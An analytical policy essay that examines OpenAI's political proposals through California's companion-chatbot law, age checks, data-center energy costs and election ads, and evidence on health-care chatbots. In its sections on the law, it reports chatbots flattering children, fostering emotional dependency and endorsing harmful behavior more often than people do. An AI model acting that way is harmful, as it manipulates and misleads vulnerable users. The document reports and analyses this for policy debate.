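In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed a modest law on companion chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations. Newsom feared that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban", because few companies could promise that a chatbot would never do such things. The bill's sponsor was the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, whose head, Jim Steyer, told Newsday that the veto was "deeply disappointing".

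Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure that revived much of the vetoed bill. OpenAI filed its own, narrower measure in December. On 9 January 2026, ten days before Lehane's essay, the two groups dropped their measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* called the alliance surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored.

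Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the joint measure, says it would have required age assurance, given parents control over their children's use and prohibited advertising aimed at children. It would also have stopped chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026), Steyer calls it the strongest such measure "in the nation's history".

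Other child-safety groups disagreed. In March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The advocacy group Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes" and weak enforcement, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The groups also objected to using a ballot measure. Voters have to accept or reject a measure as written, and California's legislature generally can't amend it later without voters' approval, unless the measure allows it. That is a strong objection when the technology changes every few months. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold, and legislators built on its framework, which OpenAI had helped shape, in SB 1119 and a parallel bill.

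### SB 1119

The legislature passed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 31 August 2026. The final Senate vote was 39 to 0. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that offer companion chatbots in California to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that admit users under 18 must also:

- limit a child by default to one hour in a single session and two hours a day;
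- turn off push notifications by default, along with the chatbot's memory of past conversations, although users aged 16 and 17 may have memory if the company adds safeguards;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support or flattering them excessively;
- respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide by notifying a linked parent or connecting the child directly to a crisis line;
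- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and later submit to independent audits.

Only a parent with a linked account can change the default settings. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a single intentional violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $150 million. Families can sue over actual harm.

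These rules begin on 1 July 2027. The first audits of existing chatbots aren't due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. That exemption probably covers most companies that sell chatbots as friends or partners, even though the law is about companion chatbots.

The June version of the bill had been tougher. It would have required yearly audits instead of one every two years, allowed punitive damages and given companies 12 hours to alert a linked parent to a substantial risk of harm. Companies would also have had to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them.

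Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that late amendments on 28 August softened the bill by narrowing when families could sue, and that Altman tried to speak with Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. OpenAI (2026) sent Newsom a letter of support dated the same day as the amendments. This suggests that the final wording mattered to OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was responsible for it, because the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups were also asking for changes.

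In its letter, OpenAI defends memory, saying it helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and notice worrying patterns. The final law largely accommodates this by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. OpenAI also lists quiet hours, study hours and break reminders among ChatGPT's protections for teenagers, but no daily limit, so it may have to add one.

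OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day it passed, in a post by its vice president for global policy, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). It formally endorsed the bill on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), when only Newsom's decision remained. Newsom signed the bill the next day at an event that Maria Raine attended (*New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, Education Week, 2026).

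### Companion bots after January

SB 1119 doesn't ban companion bots for children, and OpenAI no longer asks for a ban. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI supports "privacy-preserving age assurance", parental controls and safeguards against "manipulative, or deceptive interactions". Age assurance is looser than age verification because it can include OpenAI's predictions of a user's age. The agenda doesn't mention time limits, but it is tougher than Lehane's essay in other ways, since it includes independent audits, regular risk assessments and government enforcement.

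A teachers' union, CFT, wanted California to prohibit chatbots from simulating "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship" with children. The committee's analysis suggested that the bill's author consider following a New York bill that would do more to meet such requests. The final law bars simulated romance and claims of a special relationship but still allows a chatbot to act as a child's friend.

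The case for stricter rules relies heavily on lawsuits and reports from parents, which show that terrible conversations happen but not how often. The committee also cites a study in *Science*, which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people's answers did. This is a good reason to worry about flattery, though the study wasn't specifically about children. The committee quotes other research suggesting that companion chatbots can comfort people during stress or loss, when other support is hard to find.

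Regulating behavior is the better approach for ChatGPT, which teenagers use for many things besides companionship, but it is poorly suited to an app designed only to act as a user's girlfriend. Keeping children out of such apps is simpler than auditing every conversation, and Character.AI, a leading companion company, announced its own ban on users under 18 in October 2025 after several lawsuits. A candidate could propose banning minors from products marketed as companions and setting behavior rules for everything else. Lehane may have meant roughly this.

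### Bills in Congress

The federal bill closest to Lehane's January wording is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. A typed birth date wouldn't count as verification, and a prediction model that misses 12% of minors probably wouldn't either. The bill would also ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

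Two other bills are milder. The CHAT Act, from Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent. The SAFE BOTS Act, which a House subcommittee approved in December 2025, would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to AI, offer crisis resources and suggest breaks. It would also override state laws on the same points, so it could weaken protections in California.

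Congress had passed none of these bills by 31 August, when O'Leary wrote that California was acting "in the absence of federal action", and none appears to have become law since. Like Sanders's bill, they will lapse in January unless they pass before then.

### Privacy and free speech

Age checks also affect adults, because a company can't identify children without assessing everyone. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and crimes, and many would rather not show ID first. Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025, Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' IDs from an outside company that handled age appeals. Persona's seven-day deletion rule reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

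The usual reply is that a company can learn someone's age without learning much else. Under a California law that takes effect in 2027, the operating system asks for the user's age during device setup and tells each app only which of four age brackets the user is in. Web browsers might not provide this information, and in those cases Eichen and Leong expect chatbot companies to follow rules that the state's attorney general proposed in May. The proposed rules allow age checks by face analysis, government ID or a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the user is a minor.

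The proposed rules sensibly reject self-declared ages, but the device signal also relies on an age typed in during setup, and a child who sets up a phone alone can lie. California has accepted a less accurate check in exchange for more privacy, which is probably reasonable for most families.

The constitutional objection to age checks is that they burden adults' right to read and speak anonymously, and minors' right to information. In its main recent ruling on such checks, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages, because states may keep such material from minors and the burden on adults was incidental. But most of what a chatbot produces is lawful for a 15-year-old to read, so the ruling only partly supports chatbot laws.

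Rulings on other services are mixed:

- In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.
- In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to rule on the age checks in California's 2024 social media law because they hadn't taken effect. SB 1119 borrows that law's standard, so a later challenge could affect chatbots too.
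- In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law on age checks in app stores, comparing it to making bookstores verify the age of every customer.

AI companies may also argue that a chatbot's output is itself protected speech. A Florida judge rejected that defense early in a case against Character.AI, which has since settled. The Assembly committee's staff think other courts should reject it too, and cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that protection may weaken as AI makes choices no human made. But they also quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warns that restricting AI's speech "might violate the rights of human beings". Users' rights are the stronger ground for a challenge, because a teenager who asks a chatbot about depression has rights whether or not its output is protected.

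The chatbot law has attracted less opposition than a social media law that Newsom signed the same day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged him to veto the social media law, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

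SB 1119 is also easier to defend than a law that keeps people out until they prove their age, because a company can let an adult who refuses a check use the children's version. The adult would lose some features and face the two-hour limit, which is a nuisance for someone who works with a chatbot all day but a smaller burden than losing access. The rules on what a chatbot may express are probably harder to defend. To enforce the rule on flattery, for example, a court would have to decide how much praise a child's essay deserves.

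## Energy and data centers

Lehane's fifth proposal, "Treat infrastructure as destiny", is about power plants and data centers. He argues that without "massive investment in energy and data infrastructure" the US can't win the AI race or give Americans a fair chance. His one supporting comparison is that China added about 440 gigawatts of energy capacity in 2024, while the US added about 50. He also says that AI infrastructure "should lower electricity costs, create union jobs, strengthen grids during emergencies" and speed up clean and reliable energy "from geothermal to nuclear".

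That "should" could be a prediction or a demand, but Lehane offers candidates neither the evidence they would need to support a prediction nor the law they would need to enforce a demand.

### China's 440 gigawatts

The two figures are close to the official ones. Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity up 14.6 pct in 2024* (2025) reports that China had 3,350 GW of capacity at the end of 2024, 14.6% more than a year earlier. That implies an increase of about 427 GW. Another official release, from gov.cn (2025), puts new renewable capacity at 373 GW, or 86% of all new capacity, which implies about 434 GW in all. For the US, Utility Dive (2025) quotes a federal figure of 48.6 GW. Unlike China's total, the US figure excludes rooftop solar, which would add only a few gigawatts.

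The gap in new generating capacity between China and the US widened in 2025. China added about 540 GW, based on the totals in Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026), while the US added 53 GW.

Capacity is the most that a power plant can produce at any moment, and few plants run at their maximum all year. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so 100 GW of solar running at 20% of capacity averages 20 GW, compared with 90 GW for the same capacity in nuclear plants running at 90%. Solar made up 278 GW of the capacity China added in 2024. At the end of 2025, wind and solar were 47.3% of China's capacity but produced 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

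China's lead is considerably smaller when measured by electricity generated rather than capacity. Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024* reports that Chinese generation grew 4.6% that year to 9,418 terawatt-hours, an average increase of about 47 GW. This total seems to leave out small producers such as rooftop panels, and the growth in Chinese consumption suggests the increase was nearer 70 GW. American generation grew by roughly 3%, or about 14 GW on average. So China added three to five times as much electricity as the US, compared with the nine times that Lehane's figures suggest. That is still a very large lead, and panels connected late in 2024 contributed little to that year's generation. But AI also requires advanced chips, which China's developers have been short of because of US export controls.

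### The request for 100 gigawatts a year

Lehane (2025) had made the same comparison three months earlier, with slightly different numbers (429 GW and 51 GW), in a letter to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the government to set a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. He also asked for faster permits, new transmission lines, federal loans and loan guarantees, and an extension of the tax credit for semiconductor factories to cover AI data centers. The January essay repeats the warning but not the target or the other requests.

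The US has never come close to adding 100 GW of generating capacity in a year. The record is 58 GW, set in 2002, when almost all the new capacity was natural gas (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2025). In February, the agency's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reported that developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026. They had planned 64 GW for 2025 but completed 53 GW. If they fall short by the same proportion, they will add about 71 GW in 2026.

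Solar makes up 51% of the 2026 plans, batteries 28% and wind 14%. Geothermal and nuclear, the two sources Lehane names, make up very little. Batteries are useful for moving electricity from noon to evening, but they don't generate any, so a target that counts them alongside gas plants isn't very informative. A better target would be the amount of power the grid can rely on in its busiest hours, since that is when shortages happen.

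### How a data center changes other people's bills

Much of an electricity bill pays for fixed costs, such as lines, substations and power plant construction, which stay the same however much power people use. A new data center affects other customers' bills mainly by changing these costs and the number of kilowatt-hours they are spread over.

Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A large data center then buys 2 billion more, and the utility charges everyone the same rate.

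| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Kilowatt-hours sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | Household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.0 billion | 10 billion | 10.0¢ | $1,000 |
| It uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12 billion | 8.3¢ | $833 |
| It needs new lines and plants costing $300 million a year | $1.3 billion | 12 billion | 10.8¢ | $1,083 |
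| It closes, and the new equipment remains | $1.3 billion | 10 billion | 13.0¢ | $1,300 |

In this example, the data center lowers other people's bills as long as new equipment costs less than the break-even point of $200 million a year, so Lehane's claim is possible. The last row shows why regulators worry about a company that asks for a huge connection and then changes its plans.

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms for very big electricity customers, designed to keep these costs off everyone else's bill. It can require a data center to pay for its own connection, sign a long contract, pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, and pay a fee if it leaves early. Ohio's regulators approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, new data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for. Connection requests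 then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests many of the original requests were speculative.

Even under a tariff like Ohio's, a data center can pay for all the wires it needs and still raise electricity prices for other customers. In many states, utilities buy power in a regional market, and when demand outgrows supply, the price rises for every buyer.

### What has happened to bills

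The clearest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available at times of peak demand. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to $270 for the next year, and to $333 for the year beginning June 2027. A price cap kept it from going higher. PJM's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $23.1 billion of the cost of the last three auctions to data centers, including ones not yet built.

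A household that needs 2.5 kilowatts at the busiest hours pays about $2 a month at an auction price of $29 and about $25 a month at a price of $333. The monitor blamed data centers for about 40% of the cost of the latest auction, or $10 of that $25. That adds up to about $120 a year, which is enough for people to notice, though these numbers are rough because utilities pass on the cost in different ways.

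Nationally, however, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to see prices fall after inflation, because more customers shared the fixed costs. The two findings are compatible because early data centers could often use spare capacity, whereas PJM auction prices rose when it ran out. Wiser's data also end before the higher auction prices reached customers, so they are a poor guide to how another few years of fast construction would affect prices.

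Virginia has more data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's research commission, concluded that the rates at the time divided costs fairly, but that data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household bill by 2040, before inflation. State regulators have since approved separate terms for large customers, starting in 2027.

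A candidate could therefore defend Lehane's claim more easily in a place with spare power and a strong tariff than in Ohio or Pennsylvania, which are both in PJM.

### OpenAI's promise to pay its own way

Lehane told candidates in his essay that AI infrastructure should lower electricity bills, but the next day his employer, OpenAI, promised only not to raise them. In *Stargate Community*, OpenAI commits to "paying our own way on energy" and says the data centers in its $500 billion Stargate program won't make local people's electricity more expensive. Reuters' *OpenAI unveils plan to keep data-center energy costs in check* (2026) reported that each site would get its own plan, shaped by local concerns.

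Even the weaker promise is hard to check. OpenAI may bring its own power supply or pay for upgrades to the local grid, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) reported that many details were still unclear. Nobody can observe what a town's bills would have been without the data center, so outsiders would need to see the contract with the utility. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI supports disclosing electricity use and government agreements, with exceptions for trade secrets and commercially sensitive information. Those exceptions could easily cover the contract.

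The same agenda supports large-load tariffs that make data centers pay "the incremental costs they create". A state could read that narrowly, as the cost of new equipment, or broadly, to include higher market prices. In PJM, the broad reading matters much more. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* notes that OpenAI's April paper supports something like the institute's older proposal for an American Grid Infrastructure Fund, which would collect money from the booming data center industry to modernize the grid. It urges Congress to hold OpenAI to that position.

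OpenAI's largest announced project shows how a company can avoid pushing up the market price. In August, OpenAI (2026) agreed to take about 8 GW of computing at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, and said it would pay the project's own energy and infrastructure costs. The site would supply much of its own power, with plans for up to 10 GW of new generation. But 9.2 GW of that is natural gas, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. This differs from the geothermal and nuclear power in Lehane's essay.

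Lehane's claim about strengthening the grid is better supported. Utilities build enough capacity to meet demand in the few hottest and coldest hours of the year, so a customer who cuts back in those hours saves everyone the cost of a plant that would sit idle most of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that the existing American grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, at times of peak demand. In his October letter, Lehane wrote that OpenAI designs its data centers to reduce their use at peak times and to return power to the grid.

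Data centers have a reason not to cut their power use voluntarily, because they lose money whenever their expensive chips stop. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to cut back during grid emergencies, which is more dependable than relying on volunteers. Lehane could have recommended that law to candidates in other states.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centers employ many people during construction and few afterward. The Virginia commission found that a typical one needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction, which lasts a year or more, and about 50 once it opens. OpenAI forecasts 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term jobs for Pike County. If the construction figure counts each year of one person's work as a separate job, as such forecasts often do, it means an average of about 5,800 people on site at a time.

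Even so, 2,500 permanent jobs would transform Pike County, which has about 27,000 people. They would matter much less in a suburb of Columbus, and few counties get one of the largest projects in the country.

The contracts determine whether the jobs are union jobs. OpenAI's June agenda supports incentives for registered apprentices and for project labor agreements, in which a developer settles pay and conditions with unions before work begins. These incentives are weaker than requirements, but they give candidates something specific to propose.

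Lehane also told the White House that OpenAI's plans alone would require an estimated 20% of the existing workforce in some skilled trades over five years. That demand is good for electricians, but it will probably raise costs and lengthen waits for anyone building a house or a hospital in the same region. The essay doesn't mention these drawbacks.

### Opposition in both parties

Public opinion moved quickly against data centers in 2026. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polling in which opposition rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes views shifting from cautious optimism to largely negative, with bipartisan complaints about electricity rates, water and jobs.

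OpenAI was directly involved in one of the best-known fights over data centers. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a data center, then settled after the developer sued. OpenAI and Oracle broke ground there in 2026. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate, held a rally in front of the site two months later. He called for state and federal moratoria on new data centers days before winning his primary.

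Republicans were often just as hostile to data centers. Chuck Gray won the primary for Wyoming's open House seat after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor ran ads against "data center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent. Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, spent more than $2 million on a primary ad promising protection from data centers that "jack up utility rates". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Donalds presented this promise as standing with Trump, whose administration had proposed a "ratepayer protection pledge" for data center companies.

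Party strategists reacted more slowly than candidates. In August, Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned AI companies that data centers had become "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" (Isenstadt, *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*, 2026). The following month, Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, advised Republican candidates to emphasize the conditions they would put on development (Isenstadt, *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide*, 2026). Lehane had suggested a similar approach in January, but as a way to win on the issue, whereas Fabrizio offered it as a way to survive it.

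### Counting the ads

Lehane acknowledged the backlash in his November essay on the 2028 race. By early October, he wrote, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers. He thinks data centers became "a proxy", both "naturally and by design", for worries about living costs, corporate power and communities losing control. He saw "little room to be 'for' AI infrastructure, only varying degrees of 'against.'"

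Independent counts confirm the trend but not his exact figure. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026), published three days before the vote, cites data from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact showing that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on data center ads in the general election. Democrats spent $140 million of it and Republicans $28 million. The $140 million would be a fifth of Democratic spending only if the total were $700 million. AdImpact projected $11.6 billion in political advertising for the whole cycle, so the Democrats' total was almost certainly far higher.

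Lehane could still be right, because a fifth of ads is different from a fifth of the money, and he may have counted only the ads running at that moment. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* also explains that each ad gets at most three issue tags, so the count can miss passing mentions. Still, candidates who read "one in five" as a share of campaign budgets would greatly overestimate how much Democrats spent on the subject.

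The Democratic lead also came late. From January to August, the parties spent almost the same amount on ads mentioning data centers in races for Congress and governor, about $22 million each, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Other counts use different measures:

- More than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers by late September, according to an Absecon Group analysis covered by Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*.
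- Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads on "tech accountability", a broader category, in 136 races for Congress and governor, compared with just two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep using the message.

Almost none of the money went to defending data centers. AdImpact told Otterbein and Thompson that it couldn't identify any overtly positive ad, although it had earlier described one in Texas. More than half of the spending, about $95 million, went to ads in Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing.

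Lehane also offered another explanation for the backlash. According to Stanciuc, he said OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese Communist Party influence operations that posted comments and images claiming AI construction was raising household bills. Such operations may exist, but people in Ohio could see their electricity bills for themselves, and their grid's independent monitor had reached much the same conclusion as the posts.

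OpenAI planned to start calling its data centers "AI compute campuses" after the election and to offer host communities new compacts, according to *OpenAI's post-election power play* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It also planned to propose state legislation giving residents a say in how companies build the projects and what the community gets in return. The new name is unlikely to help residents with their electricity bills, but the legislation could make a real difference, depending on whether "a say" includes the power to refuse a project.

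### Sanders, moratoria and the Iraq vote

Lehane ended his January proposal by predicting that "not even Sen. Bernie Sanders could oppose data centers" that cut costs, modernize energy sources, create union jobs and help beat the Chinese Communist Party. The prediction covers only data centers that do all four things. Lehane didn't say that existing ones do, so Sanders's opposition to them doesn't refute it.

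Sanders was still a strange choice of example, because his objections went well beyond electricity. He had called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers in December 2025, a month before the essay. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to impose one until Congress passed national safeguards. He argued that AI was enriching a few billionaires, threatening millions of jobs and isolating people from one another, and that a pause would give democracy time to catch up. Lower power bills would not resolve those concerns, since the data centers would still run AI. He might accept new data centers after Congress had dealt with those problems, but Lehane's four conditions don't include them.

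By November, Lehane was treating the moratorium as a serious threat. He imagined a moderator at an early event in the 2028 Democratic primary asking candidates to raise their hands if they support one, and the US losing its AI lead to China six months later for lack of computing power. According to Stanciuc, he compared backing a moratorium to "the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", meaning a popular position that later ruins the people who took it.

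Voting in 2002 to authorize the Iraq War did hurt some Democrats, most famously Hillary Clinton in 2008, and a candidate who backed a moratorium could also come to regret it. But unlike that vote, a show of hands at a primary event would have no legal force. The winner of the 2028 election won't take office until January 2029, so the show of hands could not cause a US shortage of computing power six months after the event.

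## Health care and science

The last of the six proposals, "Transform healthcare and science", is also the vaguest, and science appears only in its heading. Lehane writes that AI can make health care "better, cheaper, and more accessible", and that it will change costs so much that the old fights over public and private coverage become obsolete. He adds that families far from care already rely on AI and that "laws should reflect that reality", but he doesn't name any laws.

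Families in the US can legally ask a chatbot about a rash. The law mostly limits what a company can claim its chatbot does and what AI can do after the conversation, such as prescribing a drug. Lehane doesn't tell candidates which of these limits he wants to loosen.

### The 500,000 messages

Lehane's only statistic is that people in "healthcare deserts" send over 500,000 health messages a week. It comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a report published two weeks before his essay, which counted an average of more than 580,000 a week over four weeks in late 2025. The report's term is "hospital deserts", meaning places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general or children's hospital, even if they have a clinic nearby.

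OpenAI doesn't explain how it located users or decided which messages were about health. Websites usually locate visitors by internet address, which can be wrong by many miles, enough to misjudge whether someone is in a hospital desert. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, an OpenAI manager described the messages as "classified as healthcare" and the senders as "living in" hospital deserts. But the report refers only to locations, so the count may include visitors, such as tourists in Yellowstone.

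The report also omits the share of all American health messages that come from these places, but two of its tables allow an estimate. One gives the number of desert messages in each state, and the other gives the percentage of the state's health messages that they make up. For Oregon:

54,660 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 1.6 million health messages

Repeating this for every state gives about 555,000 messages from hospital deserts (places more than half an hour from a hospital), or 0.4% of the roughly 130 million total.

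One of the tables probably contains a mistake. OpenAI labels its message counts as monthly, but they add up to about what it reports for a single week. Either the label is wrong, which is more likely, or the weekly figure is about four times too high. The 0.4% is about the same in both cases.

Even a perfect count of messages couldn't show that people rely on AI "for better outcomes", as Lehane puts it, because a message that gets a dangerous answer counts as much as one that gets a good answer. Each follow-up question also counts as another message. In place of data on outcomes, OpenAI offers encouraging stories that it selected itself, such as one about a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost her vision. ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, and the mother went to the hospital and recovered most of her sight.

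Lehane's claims about insurance are better supported. ChatGPT gets 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week on the subject, though that figure isn't limited to hospital deserts. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that people use it to decode bills, spot overcharges and appeal denials. Demand for this help is high, since nearly 60% of insured Americans told the research group KFF in 2023 that they'd had problems using their insurance, according to Fortune (2026). This use of a chatbot is also fairly safe, because patients can check a draft letter before sending it.

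### Trials with patients

In studies of AI health advice, the software often does very well on its own, but the people using it improve much less. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used any source they liked. The chatbots alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

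In the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading answers, according to Nature Asia (2026). The models, including GPT-4o, are now long out of date. But a higher exam score wouldn't help if the patient never mentions the important symptom. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) therefore tests whether a model asks key questions before it answers.

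Google has tried to improve how AI talks with patients. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 American adults with a doctor's visit coming up. All of them used the same Gemini model, but for most of them it followed a set procedure of asking about the problem, explaining what to expect, and then building a list of questions for the doctor. Among those who answered the survey, 73.8% of people who used this version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used a plain chatbot. Every participant used AI, so the study can't show that either version is better than preparing without it. Patients' ratings also didn't track those of the doctors who reviewed the conversations, so patient satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good.

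OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product on 60 cases they had written, each varied in 16 ways. They found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, telling some patients who needed an emergency room to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

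Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this figure comes from only 64 responses to variations on four cases, two of asthma and two of a diabetic emergency. The test also made the chatbot answer with a single letter and barred it from asking questions. When they gave the original versions of those four cases to six other leading models, the error rate was 17% with the same format and 50% when the models answered in their own words. All the free-text "errors" were advice to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow.

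The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies, but the 17% figure isn't reassuring, because all of those errors came from a single asthma case. Newer models have the same weakness. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but that all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

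### Trials with clinicians

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Researchers randomly gave about half of 103 clinical officers, who have three-year diplomas, an AI assistant in their medical records system. Expert reviewers preferred the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, because failures were rare in both groups.

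Reviewers judged more than nine in ten of the assistant's most serious warnings to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of them.

American doctors did something similar with a much newer model. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, updated 2026), 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist. Doctors with GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but they left out many of its good suggestions and scored lower than the leading models did alone.

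Wu and colleagues also found that following the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the advice left out something important. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. For a family with no doctor nearby, that comparison favors the chatbot over doing nothing, and it is the best argument for Lehane's proposal. But doctors had prepared those case descriptions, and the first trial showed that results can be much worse when patients describe their own symptoms.

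### The laws that would have to change

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can check the reasons for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, so consumer chatbots avoid device rules mainly by not claiming to diagnose or treat anyone.

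In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software for clinicians and on low-risk wellness products. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". The law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance on clinician software had not fundamentally changed. Gonzalez and Newberger noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither guidance document specifically mentions AI.

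In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that could matter more to patients. It sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*, and Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies were among those who commented. The paper isn't binding, but it could lead to an approval route for chatbots that openly give medical advice.

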